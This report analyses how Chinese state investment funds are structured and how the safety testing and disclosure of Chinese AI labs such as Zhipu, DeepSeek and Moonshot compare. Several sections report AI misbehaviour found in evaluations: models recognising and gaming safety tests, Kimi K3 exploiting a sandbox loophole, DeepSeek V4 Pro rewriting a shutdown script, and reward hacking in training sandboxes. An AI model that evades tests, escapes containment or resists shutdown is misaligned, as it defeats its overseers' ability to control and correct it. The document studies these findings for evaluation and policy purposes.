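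The exemption from blame therefore depends on local rules. Guangzhou's development zone adopted some of the most generous rules around the start of 2025, allowing a total loss on a single seed-stage investment. Shanghai's state-asset regulator has trial rules on assessment and exemption, which its official explainer describes as one of three parts of a single system. In the newest part, its guidance of April 2026, the city tells state-owned funds to respect the long cycles and high risks of private equity.

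Under these rules, managers who lose money are excused if they were diligent. They don't have to excuse a founder who misses a listing date, and the diligence condition may even encourage them to enforce every contract.

In January 2026, the planning agency and three ministries followed up with *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）*, the trial rules on what government funds may invest in. The rules forbid funds from guaranteeing a company's debts or disguising loans as investments to hide local government borrowing. Lianhe expects this to free start-ups from the pressure of fixed repayments, which seems optimistic because the ban concerns hidden government debt and does not mention redemption clauses. An ordinary redemption clause tied to a listing date is probably still allowed.

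The planning agency also published a national scorecard. Policy alignment carries 60 percent of the weight and the planning of industry across regions 30 percent, which leaves little for financial results. Lianhe gives the marks for a number of items:

| What the fund does | Points |
|---|---|
| Puts at least 90% of its money into priority fields | 10 |
| Puts at least 70% into young or small companies, or holds investments for five years on average | 5 |
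| Gets at least half its capital from outside the government budget | 5 |
| Helps to solve a "chokepoint" problem in a field such as chips or basic software | 3 for one field, 5 for several |
| Produces new patents or technical results | 0.5 each, up to 3 |
| Makes no *fantou* demand | 3 |
| Does not make companies move their registered address | 3 |

On this scale, a fund earns the full five points for patience if it holds its investments for an average of five years. A fund that mostly backs young or small companies gets the same five points however soon it sells. A leading lab is neither young nor small by a venture fund's standards, so its investors would have to earn the points by holding their investments long enough or by also backing many smaller companies.

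The national scorecard also conflicts with Bao'an's. It gives a government fund three points for demanding no local reinvestment and none for demanding more than 1.5 times its contribution. Bao'an's gave sub-funds 15 points for delivering such reinvestment in full. Because the planning agency grades the government funds above those sub-funds, one manager could be graded under both. Bao'an may have changed its scorecard since 2024, so anyone studying a lab with Shenzhen money would need to check the current version.

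Poor scores should have consequences. The agency will link the results to funds' credit records and publish them in some form, according to *Govt funds for investment in reform focus* (Ouyang and Zhang, 2026).

Official policy has since moved partly back towards control. The State Council's June 2026 guidance on private investment funds concentrated on supervision and preventing risk. The rating firm Dagong now describes compliance and controllable risk as rigid requirements for government funds. A manager who reads the 2025 and 2026 documents together could reasonably conclude that losing money is still dangerous.

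### Zhipu's city investors

Zhipu's fundraising in 2025 shows what happens when several cities want the same lab. Beijing had backed the company for years. Between March and July 2025, Zhipu announced money from Beijing and four other cities, and the press reported these amounts:

| City | Date | Investor | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | March 3 | An industrial fund of Hangzhou City Investment Group, and Shangcheng Capital | More than 1 billion yuan |
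| Zhuhai | March 13 | Huafa Group, a city-owned conglomerate | 500 million yuan |
| Chengdu | Later in March | The city's high-tech zone | 300 million yuan |
| Beijing | April | Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund | 200 million yuan |
| Shanghai | July 2 | Pudong Venture Capital and Zhangjiang Group | 1 billion yuan |

The announcements give some indication of what the cities hoped to get. Zhipu said that Hangzhou's money would help it serve businesses in Zhejiang province and the wider Yangtze River Delta. The Shanghai investors planned to work with Zhipu on computing infrastructure in the city. The contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell whether these plans were binding *fantou* terms or ordinary publicity.

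If the company registry shows that a Zhipu subsidiary appeared in Zhuhai or Chengdu soon after the investment, that would suggest the investment came with a local condition. The number of employees for whom the subsidiary pays social insurance would show whether it does any real work. Bao'an uses roughly the same test to decide whether an investment counts.

Beijing's investment was the one most closely tied to a decision that affects safety. The money was reportedly meant to support Zhipu's open-source models, whose weights the company cannot recall after release. But Zhipu had already announced plans to open-source new models that year, so the fund was probably backing an existing decision.

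Competition among cities to invest in Zhipu may also have weakened each city's influence over it. Three cities invested within a month, shortly after DeepSeek's success had made local governments want AI companies of their own. If Chengdu had asked for too much, Zhipu could have turned to another city. A lab with only one willing city would find it much harder to refuse that city's demands.

The announced sums total about 3 billion yuan. That would have bought more than 6 percent of Zhipu even at its January 2026 share offering price, yet WireScreen puts government bodies' stake at 4.9 percent. Perhaps some of the money had not arrived, or WireScreen left out some of the shares held by city-owned companies. Either way, an announced investment is weak evidence of a final stake.

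Zhipu went public about ten months after the cities invested in March 2025. Chinese company law bars holders of pre-listing shares from selling for a year after the listing, so the March investors can first sell in January 2027, 22 months after they bought. This gives them an interest in Zhipu's share price that month. A late model or a serious accident could hurt the price, so their interest does not clearly favour either speed or care.

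Zhipu signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, before any of the five investments in the table, so none of them can explain why it signed.

### What economists have measured

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of state venture money in Chinese AI. It traces money from 1,863 government venture funds, through 6,514 intermediate funds, to the companies that received it, and compares this with 331,302 private venture investments. The data cover 2000 to 2023 and include over 9,000 AI firms, identified by keywords in their business registrations.

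Government funds tended to pick AI firms that had produced less software than those private investors chose. The state-backed firms then grew faster, and their software production had risen by 500 percent by 2023. They did not overtake the privately backed firms in total output because they had started from a lower base.

Choosing weaker firms suggests that state investors are willing to take financial risks. They may also have few alternatives, because many local funds have to invest near home and a poor province may have few strong AI firms. The study does not randomly assign money to firms, so it cannot rule out that officials spotted companies that were about to grow anyway.

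Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the study, reports that 4,115 AI firms received both government and private money, and that 71 percent of them got government money first. The brief's interpretation is that government investment served as a signal that private investors followed. Government funds may invest earlier anyway, which would produce the same order without any signal.

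The summary gives the number of AI firms as over 9,000 in one place and the number of "AI-related firms" as 1.4 million in another. It also says the 4,115 firms make up 52 percent of government portfolios and 27 percent of private ones. If those are percentages of firms, the two portfolios together contain about 19,000 firms. The brief probably mixes several definitions of an AI firm, so the 9,000 figure is best quoted only as the number the researchers identified by keyword.

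*Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023) describes an experiment on how fund managers regard state investors. In late 2019, 688 managers each rated 20 invented profiles of possible limited partners on a scale of 1 to 10. The profiles varied at random, including in whether the investor had government ties. The company running the survey gave managers a reason to answer honestly by promising to introduce them to real investors who matched their preferences.

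Government ties lowered the average rating by 0.114 points. By the study's estimate, a typical manager would give up nearly $70 million of investment to avoid a state investor. Despite that large sum, the dislike was real but quite mild, because the average rating was about 6.4 and ratings typically varied by about two points.

The type of government body mattered more. Ties to the central government lowered an investor's score by 0.327 points, and provincial ties lowered it by 0.112. Local ties raised it by 0.105, though this result could be due to chance. Only privately owned fund managers disliked investors with government ties, and the best performers among them disliked them most. Managers with some government ownership were indifferent.

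In 2021, the researchers asked 361 of the same managers about the advantages and disadvantages of state investors. Their main complaint was interference in investment decisions. Fewer objected to the investors' demands about project risk or the length of investments.

That result counts against the argument that state money makes companies hurry. It may be out of date, because the survey came before the 2024 drop in listings and the wave of buyback claims. The respondents were also fund managers, who often want a quick exit themselves, rather than founders. A founder with a redemption date might have answered differently.

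Together, the two studies suggest that state funds will back weaker companies and that good private managers would prefer to avoid state funds. Both studies concern financial risk and investment terms, and neither measured whether a company tested its products for danger. Nearly all the data come from before the five labs had frontier models.

### Searching fund documents for frontier safety

The State Council's 2025 guidance has 25 numbered points but no instruction for funds to consider whether a company's AI model could cause severe harm. The January 2026 rules do not mention this either. Lianhe's account of the national scorecard includes marks for patents and chip technology but none for testing models or reporting accidents. The reported terms of DeepSeek's two funding rounds include nothing about safety.

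The word *anquan* ("safety" or "security") appears in many fund documents, so a keyword search can wrongly suggest that state investors reward AI safety. Fujian province's evaluation rules of May 2025, for example, name the *anquan* of funds as an aim, meaning that the province should not lose its money. Similarly, "Safety" in the headline of Caixin Global's *Balancing Safety, Returns and Local Economic Benefits* (2025) refers to the safety of capital.

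Fund managers might still ask about dangerous capabilities when they investigate a lab, or put a safety condition in a private contract. Searching for narrower terms, such as *shikong* (失控, loss of control) or *hongdui ceshi* (红队测试, testing by people who try to make a model misbehave), would be a better way to find such a condition. A real safety condition would also need to specify who runs the tests and what happens to the investment or the release if the model fails.

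## Measuring a lab's safety practice

If a state fund made its money conditional on safety tests, someone would have to judge whether the lab had met the condition. This would be hard because testing a model, disclosing the results, having safeguards that work, and changing decisions in response to the results are separate achievements, and each needs its own kind of evidence. A lab may have tested a model and kept the results to itself, or published results that show its safeguards failing. It may also have found a problem and launched on schedule anyway.

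### Evidence for each claim

A lab's statement that it tested a model thoroughly is worth little unless it names the tests. The statement is better evidence if an outside tester can confirm the work or someone else can repeat the method. Legal requirements are weaker evidence. China has a national standard of basic safety requirements for generative AI services, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, so a lab that runs a public chatbot has probably done some testing for content security. CSET's translators doubt that the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese labs compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. State-run tests are little help in judging a particular lab, since the state think tank CAICT anonymises most of its results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

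Disclosure is the easiest of the four to check, because anyone can see whether a lab has published a document and, usually, when. The date matters most for open-weight models. Results published a month after launch can still help a company decide whether to use a model, but by then anyone may have downloaded it.

Testing whether safeguards work requires someone to try to defeat them, preferably someone outside the lab. The tests should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that includes both kinds of test. It combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold up against common jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

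Decisions changed by safety tests leave the least evidence. The best sign is a changed launch date or a model sent back for more training, together with a test result that explains why. A lab that fixes a problem before launch looks the same from outside as one that never found any. A lab's earlier models may also have been too limited to give it much reason to stop a launch. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that American companies were debating, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

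### Published results for 31 of 857 releases

The broadest count of disclosures comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. In October 2026 it reported on 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine Chinese developers: the five independent labs, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. It counted a disclosure only if it could match a safety-evaluation result published by the developer to that specific model. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 releases, or 3.6 percent, had such a result, and that only nine of those had results available at or before launch.

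SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. For another 13, it found some safety disclosure but no result it could tie to the model. The developers may have tested many of the 813 privately, so the count measures disclosure and is weak evidence of how much testing took place.

The five start-ups had published results for 20 of their 317 releases, or 6.3 percent, and the four large groups for 11 of 540, or 2 percent. SemiAnalysis warns that the count does not treat variants of a model uniformly across developers. For example, a company that releases a model in ten sizes and publishes tests of only the largest would have a rate of 10 percent, while a company that releases and tests a single model would have a rate of 100 percent, even though both disclosed results for their most capable model. If the large groups' lists contained about three times as many variants per model as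 the start-ups' lists, that alone could account for the whole gap.

The starting date also disadvantages the large groups because they were releasing models in 2021 and 2022, when few companies anywhere published such tests and DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun did not yet exist. A fairer comparison would take each developer's most capable model from the past year and check whether its test results were available on launch day.

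What counts as a safety result isn't always obvious. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists three cybersecurity benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, alongside benchmarks for coding and general office work. A model that scores high on them is more useful to a company looking for flaws in its own software, but also more dangerous if criminals use it. The score measures the model's ability and doesn't show whether it would refuse to help a criminal.

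SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese developers, so it gives no American figure to compare with the 3.6 percent. Poor disclosure is common elsewhere too. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports on a survey of 30 leading AI agents, most of them American or Chinese. Developers had published agent-specific safety documents for only four of them.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

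The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, compares companies across countries. For its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies, three of them Chinese, in six areas. The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66, a C+.

| Area | Z.ai (Zhipu) | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
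|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- |
| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) |

The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give them. The final scores are averages of the reviewers' grades, which are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. The 0.01 gap between Zhipu and Alibaba means nothing. The gap between those two and DeepSeek is more substantial, though the American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed.

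Most of the evidence came from public documents, supplemented by a survey. Of the three Chinese companies, only Zhipu answered the survey; Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This makes the F grades for risk assessment hard to interpret. That area is supposed to cover tests that companies have run, but a company that tested in private and ignored the survey would look much like one that had not tested at all.

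The survey also helps explain why the reviewers called Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers, since answering it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. The reviewers credited Zhipu with some safety research built into its products, some useful arrangements for responding to incidents, and measures against threats from models used inside the company. They may have learned of those measures from Zhipu's answers, because the survey has a section on internal use. Even so, Zhipu and Alibaba both got a D for information sharing. The reviewers considered Alibaba's disclosures about its models' misaligned tendencies better than its peers'.

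None of the three had published a safety framework, which sets out the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The reviewers thought the three companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation. The previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), had credited mandatory content labels and incident reporting with giving Chinese companies a stronger baseline on some indicators. Because these rules apply to every Chinese company, they can raise all the Chinese grades without showing which lab takes more care.

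DeepSeek fell from a D to an F between the two editions, and Zhipu from a D to a D-. The 2026 edition added indicators for safety incidents and military use, so the lower grades don't prove that either company's practice got worse. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before Chinese labs made several of their most informative decisions. It didn't grade Moonshot, MiniMax or StepFun.

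### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that does research and consulting on AI safety, tests the models directly. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the platform covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Because one organisation tests all the models, its results should be easier to compare than the labs' own reports.

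Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. Misuse means a person asking the model for something harmful, while loss of control concerns what the model does by itself, such as deceiving its users or resisting shutdown.

The split may exist because the methods Chinese labs already use for content security, training models to refuse and filtering requests, can also reduce misuse, though this is an inference. Neither method helps much when the request is harmless and the problem is how the model carries it out. For example, a model asked to fix a program might switch off a monitoring tool that got in its way, and a filter for dangerous questions would not block that request.

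Concordia launched a second version of the platform on July 19. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. However, a risk index can rise because models become more capable, even if their safeguards are as good as before. Comparing the new indices with earlier ones also requires checking that Concordia scored the older models in the same way.

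Models' growing ability to recognise tests makes all such results less certain. In June 2026, a lab called Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could recognise when they were being tested, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026). In one case, V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that this ability rose from almost nothing to near the level of American models within a few months.

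A model may behave better when it detects signs of a test than it does in ordinary use. If so, flat scores on loss-of-control tests could hide a decline in ordinary behaviour, because detecting the tests should have raised the scores.

### Zhipu delays the weights of GLM-5.3

On August 14, 2026, Zhipu warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) describes the model as an update focused on coding, long tasks and cybersecurity, built by further training GLM-5.2's base model.

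Vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 during the delay, and Zhipu then released the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Registration also lets a company cut off a customer who misuses the model, an option Zhipu gave up when it published the weights.

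This is the clearest case at any of the five labs of a dangerous ability changing a release. It is weaker evidence that the results of the tests that followed could have changed the release date, because Zhipu had announced the length of the delay before the partners finished their work. If the partners had found on the thirteenth day that the controls were easy to remove, a release that depended on their findings would have been delayed further. They apparently found nothing that made Zhipu miss its date. The model may have been safe enough, or Zhipu may have planned to keep the date whatever they found.

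Even a short delay deprives a lab of useful attention. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that the attention DeepSeek won showed other Chinese start-ups how open release can help them attract investment and talent. Zhipu gave up two weeks of such attention, which makes its delay more credible evidence of concern than a statement would have been.

Zhipu launched a related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, very differently. The model first appeared anonymously, under the name Ox Alpha, on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models. It became popular there before Zhipu confirmed that the model was its own and released the weights. Users can't look up a developer's safety results if they don't know who the developer is, so an anonymous launch rules out proper disclosure on the first day, however well the lab has tested the model.

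### Moonshot restricts Kimi after releasing it

Outsiders have tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in some depth since July 2026. According to Lawfare, a joint American and British evaluation found it roughly equivalent to American frontier models from about six months earlier. Thorbecke reports that K3 exploited a loophole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain a model while it works, during a cybersecurity test by Frontier Security, an American organisation. Neither result shows what Moonshot itself tested before release.

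In October, Concordia AI reported that Moonshot had restricted the use of Kimi for cyber offence. Moonshot can enforce this restriction on its own service by blocking requests or closing accounts, but it can't enforce it on copies of the published weights. The restriction is still useful because few people have the hardware to run K3 themselves, but it is least effective against well-equipped attackers, who are the most worrying.

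The curb therefore counts as a decision about a danger, made about three months after the weights came out. It is unknown whether one of Moonshot's own tests prompted it or whether it was a response to customers, regulators or the outside tests.

### DeepSeek's documents from V3 to V4

DeepSeek publishes long technical reports, but for years they contained little about harm. Its December 2024 report on V3 covers the model's design, training and performance and has no section on safety testing. DeepSeek released the weights of R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, in January 2025. It did not publish R1's safety results until that September, when a fairly detailed account appeared in material accompanying a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature*. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and higher when a separate filtering system checked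 its conversations.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) shows how much effort DeepSeek puts into measuring what its models can do. The writing tests alone include a comparison with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 527 reports in Chinese. The most useful safety evidence on V4 comes from Concordia, an outside organization that DeepSeek paid to test a version called V4 Pro 0813. The results appeared on November 26, 2026, too late to be included in SemiAnalysis's count or the Future of Life Institute's grades.

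DeepSeek agreed on the fee in advance and could not revise or veto the findings, according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). A lab is more likely to commission a test when it expects to do well, so the fact that this one was commissioned may make DeepSeek look slightly better than it should, though the findings don't read like publicity.

Concordia judged V4 Pro less capable than the leading models in all five areas of dangerous ability it tested. The model could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not on its own carry out a complete attack on a live target. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might help with laboratory troubleshooting. Its safety had improved substantially since the April version.

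The safeguards were less reassuring, because the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their prompts to get round them. Guardrails, the additional protections around the model, raised its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In shutdown tests, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them. Concordia urges caution about the shutdown results because the model often recognised that it was being tested.

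With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe overall as the comparable open-weight models Concordia tested, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. A bank that uses DeepSeek's guarded service gets that level of protection, but someone who downloads the weights can leave the guardrails off. The lower scores without guardrails therefore matter more for judging DeepSeek's decision to release the weights. Even those scores may be too favourable, because Concordia tested the model through DeepSeek's servers, where nobody can retrain it to stop refusing.

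DeepSeek has also described how it contains models during training. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Liang Wenfeng, presents a system of sandboxes in which models practise tasks such as repairing software. The system is partly meant to limit reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, for example by copying a finished answer it finds online. DeepSeek runs several units of this system, and a single unit handles about 3 million sandboxes a day.

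The system lets researchers set network rules for each sandbox, so they can let a model download software from one source but not another. The sandboxes sit on a separate network from the trusted servers that run the training, and every request between them must pass through a single gateway. An agent that manages sandboxes can't grant permissions it doesn't hold.

Thorbecke presents the paper as a blunt warning that agents can be "untrustworthy", but the word appears in the sixth of seven engineering requirements, which concerns agents that damage files, use up resources or disrupt other jobs on the same machines. DeepSeek has a commercial reason to prevent such behavior, because a model that learns to cheat in training is a worse product. The work is good evidence that DeepSeek takes containment seriously as an engineering problem, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek would delay a dangerous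 model.

The problem also persists in some form. Concordia noticed that V4 Pro tended to search for answers directly or try to exploit weaknesses in the test environment, though the model found few such shortcuts.

### ByteDance's new department and MiniMax's high score

In autumn 2026, ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety. According to TechNode, it mostly finds, generates and cleans data and checks its quality. Concordia's newsletter called the department a "new safety department", which makes it sound more like a team that tests models for danger than those duties suggest. The department grew out of a data team that ByteDance set up in 2023, and its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok.

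That background may be more useful for content security than for frontier safety. But the department ranks alongside Seed, one of the model teams it used to support, so its head may be able to object to a release. The first real evidence would be a published test or a delayed launch attributed to the department.

MiniMax has the opposite problem, with an excellent score but little other evidence about its safety practice. Holistic AI, which sells tools for overseeing AI systems, gave the MiniMax M2 model 100 percent for resisting jailbreaks, according to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 87 percent, two of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 84 and 32, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 42. These are all older models. A score of 100 percent means none of the attacks Holistic AI tried worked, but an attacker who adapts to the model's answers might do much better, as Concordia's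 results for DeepSeek suggest.

### The labs compared

The table separates the four kinds of evidence and adds the Future of Life Institute's grade. "Unknown" is not a failing mark, because a lab with no known published results may still account for some of the 31 releases that SemiAnalysis found. The percentages in the safeguards column come from different organisations' tests of different models, so they are not a reliable way to rank the labs.

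| Lab | Frontier testing by or for the lab | Results published | Outside evidence on safeguards | Decision linked to a danger | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | GLM-5.3, with security partners | Hacking benchmark scores for GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3 no safer overall than DeepSeek V4 Pro with guardrails | Held back weights for two weeks | D- |
| Moonshot | Unknown | Unknown | Kimi K3 no safer overall than DeepSeek V4 Pro with guardrails; older K2 resisted 42% of jailbreaks | Curbed cyber-offence use after release; trigger unknown | Not graded |
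| DeepSeek | V4 Pro 0813, by Concordia | R1, eight months after release; V4 Pro 0813, through Concordia | V4 Pro's scores fell 40 to 65 points under attack; guardrails helped | Unknown | F |
| MiniMax | Unknown | Unknown | Older M2 resisted all of one company's jailbreaks | Unknown | Not graded |
| StepFun | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not graded |
| Alibaba | Some, on misaligned tendencies | Some, on misaligned tendencies | Two older Qwen models resisted 84% and 32% of jailbreaks | Unknown | D- |
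| ByteDance | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not graded |
| Tencent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not graded |
| Baidu | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not graded |

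## Testing whether ownership explains the differences

Zhipu held back a model's weights for two weeks because the model was good at hacking. DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to test one of its models. StepFun has no publicly known tests for severe harms. The labs also differ in how much state money they have taken, and there are three rival views of whether that matters:

- State money weakens safety practice, because public investors reward speed, local growth and national prestige.
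- State money strengthens safety practice, because the party-state wants technology it can control.
- State money makes little difference, because every lab faces the same competitors and regulators whoever owns its shares.

Each view predicts something different about what a lab will do after state investors arrive.

| | If state money weakens safety | If it strengthens safety | If it makes little difference |
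|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Fewer tests for severe harms | More tests, at least for harms that officials fear | Changes at all labs together, when rules or customers change |
| Disclosure | Fewer results, or later ones | More reports to officials, though perhaps not to the public | Depends on listing rules and customers |
| Release timing | Launches hurried to meet fund deadlines or political dates | Launches delayed when tests find a danger | Launches timed to match rivals |
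| Open weights | More, to spread Chinese technology | Fewer or later, for the most dangerous models | Depends on how the lab earns money |

Open weights are the least useful of the four outcomes for telling the views apart. The Chinese government wants foreigners to use Chinese models and also wants to control risky ones, so a state investor could plausibly push a lab either to release its weights or to withhold them.

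### Who argues for each view

Most of the people who hold these views are writing about the Chinese state in general and say little about its shareholdings.

The argument that state money weakens safety rests mainly on what officials gain from growth. Lawfare describes Chinese cities competing to reward AI developers, with Beijing, for example, offering vouchers for computing power. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on what Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) heard around July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, lists four things on which regional leaders are assessed: jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A lab that grows quickly helps its local leaders on the first three, but spending four months making its model refuse to help with a pathogen would help them on none of these measures unless something had already gone wrong.

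They also write that DeepSeek's valuation rests partly on an expectation that the state will underwrite its success. A lab that expects a rescue might take more risks, but it can also more easily delay a launch.

The opposite view rests on Beijing's interest in control. An analyst on the Sinica Podcast said the government was weighing the competitiveness of Chinese models against cybersecurity dangers and its own ability to control the models. Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models would not remain free to download.

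However, a government can control AI without making it safer. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* was unsure whether talk of export controls reflected worry about alignment (whether AI systems do what people intend) or about Chinese know-how leaking abroad. A government that feared only leaks might keep a model's weights in the country without caring how the model behaves.

The third view has the most direct support, at least on open weights. Lab leaders told Graylin and colleagues that the government had not pressed them to close their models, and described Alibaba's more closed approach as a business decision. Executives have good reason not to complain about their government to foreign visitors, which weakens this evidence. But their account fits what Moonshot technicians said in May. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports them saying that the research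 team favoured open release, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. Tech Policy Press adds that labs short of chips struggle to serve users while training their next model. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve some of those users.

### Comparing the labs

Zhipu and DeepSeek are both evidence against the view that state money weakens safety. Five cities announced investments in Zhipu in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still judged it more transparent than its Chinese peers. DeepSeek had no outside investors in 2025, and so no fund deadline to meet, yet it didn't publish R1's safety results until eight months after it released the weights.

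Moonshot and Alibaba don't fit the pattern that the two cases might suggest, in which state money makes labs more open. Government bodies own 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Beijing company, against 4.9 percent of Zhipu, but Moonshot has no known safety results of its own for Kimi K3. Alibaba can pay for AI from its established businesses, yet it scored within 0.01 of Zhipu. xAI and Mistral, which have no money from Chinese city funds, failed the same assessment.

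Even a perfect match between state backing and caution across five labs would prove little. Suppose three of the five had substantial state backing and the same three were the most careful. There are ten ways to choose three labs from five, so this match would happen by chance one time in ten, which is too often to meet researchers' usual standard of less than one in twenty. The actual match is far from perfect, and the state's share is known for only three of the five labs.

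### Before and after the state investors

Comparing each lab with its own past avoids some of these problems, because a lab's founder and history stay the same.

| Lab | State investors arrived | Before | After | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Beijing years earlier; more cities from March 2025 | Signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 | Delayed GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026 | Hong Kong listing; its models became better at hacking |
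| DeepSeek | June 2026, with many more by October | No safety section in the V3 report; late results for R1 | Outside test of V4 Pro, published in November 2026 | New ethics rules, export controls and plans to list |
| Moonshot | Mostly undated; three more in May 2026 | No known results for severe harms | Trained a new model without hacking data | Outside tests of K3; export controls |
| StepFun | January 2026 or earlier | Unknown | Unknown | Preparation for a listing |
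| MiniMax | No dated state investment | Cannot be compared | Cannot be compared | Hong Kong listing |

DeepSeek shows the clearest improvement, but the state's stake is a poor explanation for it. DeepSeek published R1's results nine months before the national AI fund invested, and the fund still has well under 1 percent of the votes. Graylin and colleagues call DeepSeek "partially state-owned", which was only barely true in July. The outside test may have had more to do with foreign customers. It is titled a "systemic risk" assessment, the phrase the European Union's AI Act uses for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act requires developers of those models to assess these dangers. The link to foreign customers is only a guess from the wording, since DeepSeek has not explained why it commissioned the test.

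Moonshot made its October curb on cyber offence while training a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before the planned release of its weights by November 4. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from both the training text and the practice environments but kept general coding skills. This is better evidence of concern than a rule on how customers may use Kimi would have been, because removing a model's refusals cannot recover data it never saw. Someone with enough computing power could still train the missing skills back in.

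Moonshot's stated aim is less demanding than the measure. The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A Chinese model that still trails the best American ones could meet that standard without any changes.

The state investors who arrived in May 2026 could have influenced the decision. K3 was probably well into training by then, which would make K3.1 Pro the first model they had much chance to influence. But over the same months, outsiders tested K3's hacking ability and officials discussed export limits with AI companies, which could also have influenced it. No public evidence connects the investors to the decision.

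All of this is provisional because, by early December, less than six months had passed since DeepSeek first took outside money in mid-2026. Training a large model takes months, and developers make many of the choices that affect its safety early, such as which data to leave out. If "0813" in the name V4 Pro 0813 is a date, DeepSeek finished that version only weeks after the national fund appeared on its register. So DeepSeek may not yet have released a model that it planned and trained entirely under its new shareholders.

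### Other explanations

Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University, where the Institute for AI International Governance works on international standards for testing AI. This background might explain why Zhipu signed the international commitment in Seoul before most of its city investors arrived. However, Moonshot's founder was a Tsinghua professor, and Moonshot did not sign the commitment or publish much about danger. A university background may make a lab more comfortable with outside researchers, but it doesn't seem to be enough to make a lab sign such commitments or publish more about danger.

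Listing duties alone don't explain the differences any better. Zhipu and MiniMax went public a day apart under the same exchange's rules, but only Zhipu is known to have delayed a model because of a danger. The prospect of listing could still influence DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have to persuade investors that a scandal won't soon wipe out the value of their shares.

Demand from foreign customers is a stronger explanation, because it gives several labs a reason to publish at the same time. Graylin and colleagues found that text chatbots earn little in China and that foreign demand now drives the labs' growth. A foreign bank choosing between Kimi and an American model may well ask for test results. MiniMax is a problem for this explanation too. It depends heavily on foreign customers, so we would expect it to disclose more than its peers, but there is no sign that it does.

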